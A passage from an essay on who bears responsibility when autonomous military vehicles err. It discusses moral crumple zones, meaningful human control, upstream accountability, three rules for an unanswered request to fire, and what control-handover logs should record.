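Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) warns against extending the operator's responsibility too far. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame in much the same way, which protects the system and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and control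 passed back to startled pilots, who had to fly in unfamiliar conditions with confusing readings. Much of the public discussion afterwards concerned the pilots' mistakes.

Elish relies on a few case studies, so she can't establish how often this happens. But her account gives armies reason to worry that the wrong person will be blamed. After a real accident, people usually blame someone, and it tends to be whoever was nearest the controls. Sparrow fears instead that nobody will be answerable. They can both be right about the same accident if the person blamed is not the one who deserves it.

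The second premise is often true of a particular event but rarely of a whole mission. A sergeant who hasn't looked at one of her two robotic vehicles for a minute may know exactly what the other is doing. She might also know that she has lost track of the first, and could order it to stop. To excuse her, an investigator would need to establish what she had missed and whether she had any sign that she was missing it.

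Whether the third premise holds depends on the kind of handover. If the soldier chose the trigger herself before the mission, as with plays and other forms of delegation, she exercised control earlier. If designers chose it and she couldn't change it, the designers exercised that control. A ten-second veto gives her formal control, but she can hardly use it if she doesn't know that the ten seconds have started.

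### Meaningful human control

A better test of control than whose finger is on the button comes from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They propose two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

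Pressing the button is neither necessary nor sufficient for a person to meet these conditions. If the sergeant approves a request to fire without reading it, the shot doesn't depend on her reasons for or against firing. A gun that shoots only at incoming drones, within limits a well-informed officer set that morning, may be under better human control.

Distribution shift and overload occur together in an ambush, but they undermine different conditions. Distribution shift undermines tracking, because software that mistakes a farmer for a gunman is no longer responding to the facts its users care about. Overload undermines tracing, at least to the sergeant, because she no longer understands what the machine is doing. If control is handed over during the ambush, both conditions can fail at once, and then only someone further from the fighting can meet the tracing condition.

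The weakness of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is that it doesn't say how well the officer must understand the software. An army could meet the tracing condition on paper by having a colonel sign a form, and the account offers no way to measure whether he understands the software.

### Responsibility before the mission

The most convincing reply to the gap argument is that it applies only to the people at the scene. Designers chose the trigger and its threshold, testers decided which conditions to try, planners decided how many robots each soldier would supervise, and a commander allowed the automatic mode. They all had time to think, and they could have known from reading about Patriot that crews can be overloaded and misled by their equipment at the same time.

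Responsibility for carelessness requires only that someone should have foreseen the kind of harm. This weakens the objection Sparrow would raise, that they couldn't predict the machine's particular choice. An engineer may not know whether a vehicle will treat smoke as a wall or ignore it, but she knows that battlefields have smoke. The directive lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure that its testing and design rules are meant to limit.

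Responsibility may be divided among so many people that none of them feels responsible. The engineer met her specification, the testers followed the test plan, the planner was short of soldiers, and the commander trusted the approval. It would help to give one named officer the job of approving the whole arrangement, including the number of robots per soldier.

The other difficulty with upstream responsibility is having enough people to exercise it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing the US military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

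Some deaths would still be nobody's fault. A vehicle may kill someone in a way no reasonable person would have foreseen, even if the army tested it thoroughly, limited its use sensibly and gave the soldier a manageable load. The state can still owe the family compensation, because it is responsible for its armed forces even when no individual is guilty. Soldiers with ordinary rifles also make honest mistakes that nobody punishes, but an army would be doing something new if it described predictable failures as mistakes of this kind.

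### Driving, sensing and shooting

How strict the rules should be depends on which task the machine takes over. Driving is usually the easiest to hand over, because a vehicle can often slow down or stop, and most errors cause delays or damage equipment. Some errors can hurt people, as with the farmer's car or the man lying in the road. A designer can reduce those dangers with speed limits and collision avoidance that stay on whether the soldier or the machine is steering.

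Sensing can contribute to a death even though a camera can't hurt anyone, because whoever decides to fire relies on it. The Patriot crew relied on a false missile symbol when it shot down the Tornado. If software selects what the sergeant sees and labels a figure as armed, it has partly chosen the target. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover an unarmed drone that supplies the picture, although someone may fire because of what it shows.

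It therefore makes sense to judge a sensing task by how its results will be used. Software that looks for potholes can take over whenever the sergeant is busy, but letting software identify people as targets requires nearly as much care as letting it control the gun. Targeting software should also show her the image along with the label.

Handing a robot control over the use of force is different from handing it other tasks because nobody can undo a shot, and because the law of war requires judgments that are hard to reduce to a label. A man with a rifle may be a militiaman, a guard or a farmer, and he may be surrendering. Soldiers get these judgments wrong too, but a soldier can shout at him or wait to see what he does.

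### Three rules for a request to fire

Suppose the ambush has begun and the sergeant is on the radio, arranging to evacuate a wounded soldier. Through the smoke, the software on her armed vehicle detects a figure 150 metres away and labels him a gunman with 90 percent confidence. It prompts her for permission to fire, but she doesn't answer.

An army could adopt any of three rules for that silence. The table also shows the result of each rule in an easier case, where an attack drone is diving at the vehicle.

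| Rule | Figure in the smoke | Diving drone | Who mainly answers for a shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shift force | Holds fire | Holds fire | The soldier who approved it |
| Shift force only within limits set beforehand | Holds fire, if the limits exclude people | Fires | The officer who set the limits |
| Let the system decide | Fires if it rates its own judgment as better than hers | Probably fires | The people who approved the decision method |

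The best argument for never shifting decisions about force to a robot is that a soldier's silence does not show whether she consents. She may have seen the figure and be unsure, or she may not know that the request exists. If silence counted as consent, an enemy could get the robot to fire by keeping her busy, perhaps with civilians nearby. The rule is also easy to teach and to check afterwards, and it holds even when the software's estimate of its own reliability is wrong.

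In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment, beginning with his Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Soldiers also kill the wrong people, as his title indicates. A human who keeps the decision may still decide badly, and an exhausted sergeant could approve every request just to clear her screen. The rule that a human must decide works only if the army also protects her attention, for example by having someone else arrange the evacuation.

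The drawback of requiring the sergeant's approval is clearest with the drone. At 25 metres per second, a drone 150 metres away arrives in six seconds, but the sergeant needed 16 seconds to respond in the earlier handback example. Waiting for her approval would mean losing the vehicle, or the soldiers if the drone were diving at a truck full of them.

An officer with time to think can set limits beforehand on when a gun may fire without approval. The officer might allow this for the next 30 minutes, only at objects in the air that are closer than 200 metres and approaching faster than 15 metres per second, and only if no friendly drones are flying nearby. A human still makes the judgment, but that person is rested and informed, and is named on the order. The American exemption for saturation attacks works in roughly this way.

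The limits must still work when smoke makes targets hard to identify. "Fire only at enemy fighters" is useless as a limit because it depends on the classification that may be wrong. Height, speed, place and time are easier to measure, though sensors can get those wrong too, and limits based on them exclude people without requiring the software to recognise a person. An enemy may learn the limits and attack at a speed they exclude. The officer can then change them, which is better than the machine changing them without the officer's knowledge.

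There is also a case for letting the system decide. Preset limits cover only the situations the officer anticipated. If the machine makes fewer mistakes than an overloaded soldier, as it did in familiar situations under the error rates assumed earlier, insisting on the soldier's judgment in 1,000 such decisions would cause 100 extra mistakes, some of which would kill civilians. Anyone who cares more about the victims than about who pulled the trigger should take this argument seriously.

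But the advantage reverses when too many of the situations are unfamiliar to the machine. The system would have to detect which situations were unfamiliar, and the tests described earlier suggest that software does this poorly. It would also have to estimate the sergeant's workload from signals that fear distorts. An error in either estimate could lead to a shot that no human had considered. Tracing is weakest in such a case because the people who approved the method might never have imagined it.

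The vehicle should therefore give the figure in the smoke the benefit of the doubt and hold fire. The drone justifies handing over the use of force within preset limits. Letting the system choose when control shifts is more defensible for driving, where it can stop if it is unsure, and testing this would show whether its estimates can be trusted at all. The conclusion about force could change, but only if trials that combined overloaded soldiers with unfamiliar targets showed that wrong shots were rarer with the machine in charge.

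### What the logs must record

Holding the right person responsible requires knowing who or what had control at each moment. Public reports on the Tornado accident don't establish this. Directive 3000.09 calls for technology and data sources that relevant personnel can audit, but it doesn't list what a system must record when control shifts.

A log that records only commands can point to the wrong person. Suppose a gun uses a ten-second veto, and its log has two entries:

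- 14:02:10: request sent to operator
- 14:02:20: no objection received, weapon fired

The sergeant appears to have had ten seconds to object but let the gun fire. A fuller log might show that the radio link delayed the request by four seconds, that a map covered it when it reached her screen, and that she was speaking on the radio throughout. In that case, she never had a real chance to object, and whoever designed the screen or allowed the use of a veto is at fault.

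To trace responsibility, the log needs at least the following:

- **Control:** who or what controlled driving, sensing and firing, and the exact time of every change.
- **Trigger:** what caused each change, including the measured value and the threshold in force.
- **The soldier's view:** what her screen and headset presented, when it reached her, and what she did in response.
- **Her other work:** how many requests were waiting, and what radio traffic and other robots required of her.
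- **The machine's view:** the raw sensor data, the labels it produced, its confidence and the software version.
- **Limits:** what the machine had permission to do, who gave it and when.

The clocks on all the equipment must be synchronized, or nobody will be able to tell whether a sergeant objected before or after a shot. A fire could also destroy a vehicle's log. Video is too large to send over a jammed link, but a short record of each change of control is small enough to send, so another vehicle could store a copy.

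The log should also record requests that the sergeant refused and shots she stopped, so that an army can count the times human control worked as well as the times it failed.

Detailed records of one soldier could worsen the problem Elish describes. If investigators have her heart rate, her eye movements and every button she pressed, but only a signature from the people who set the threshold, they will find her mistakes much more easily than anyone else's. The army should keep the test results, the known faults and the reasons for each limit with the mission log. It should also restrict the use of her bodily data, because a soldier who expects it to be used to prosecute her has a good reason to remove the sensor.
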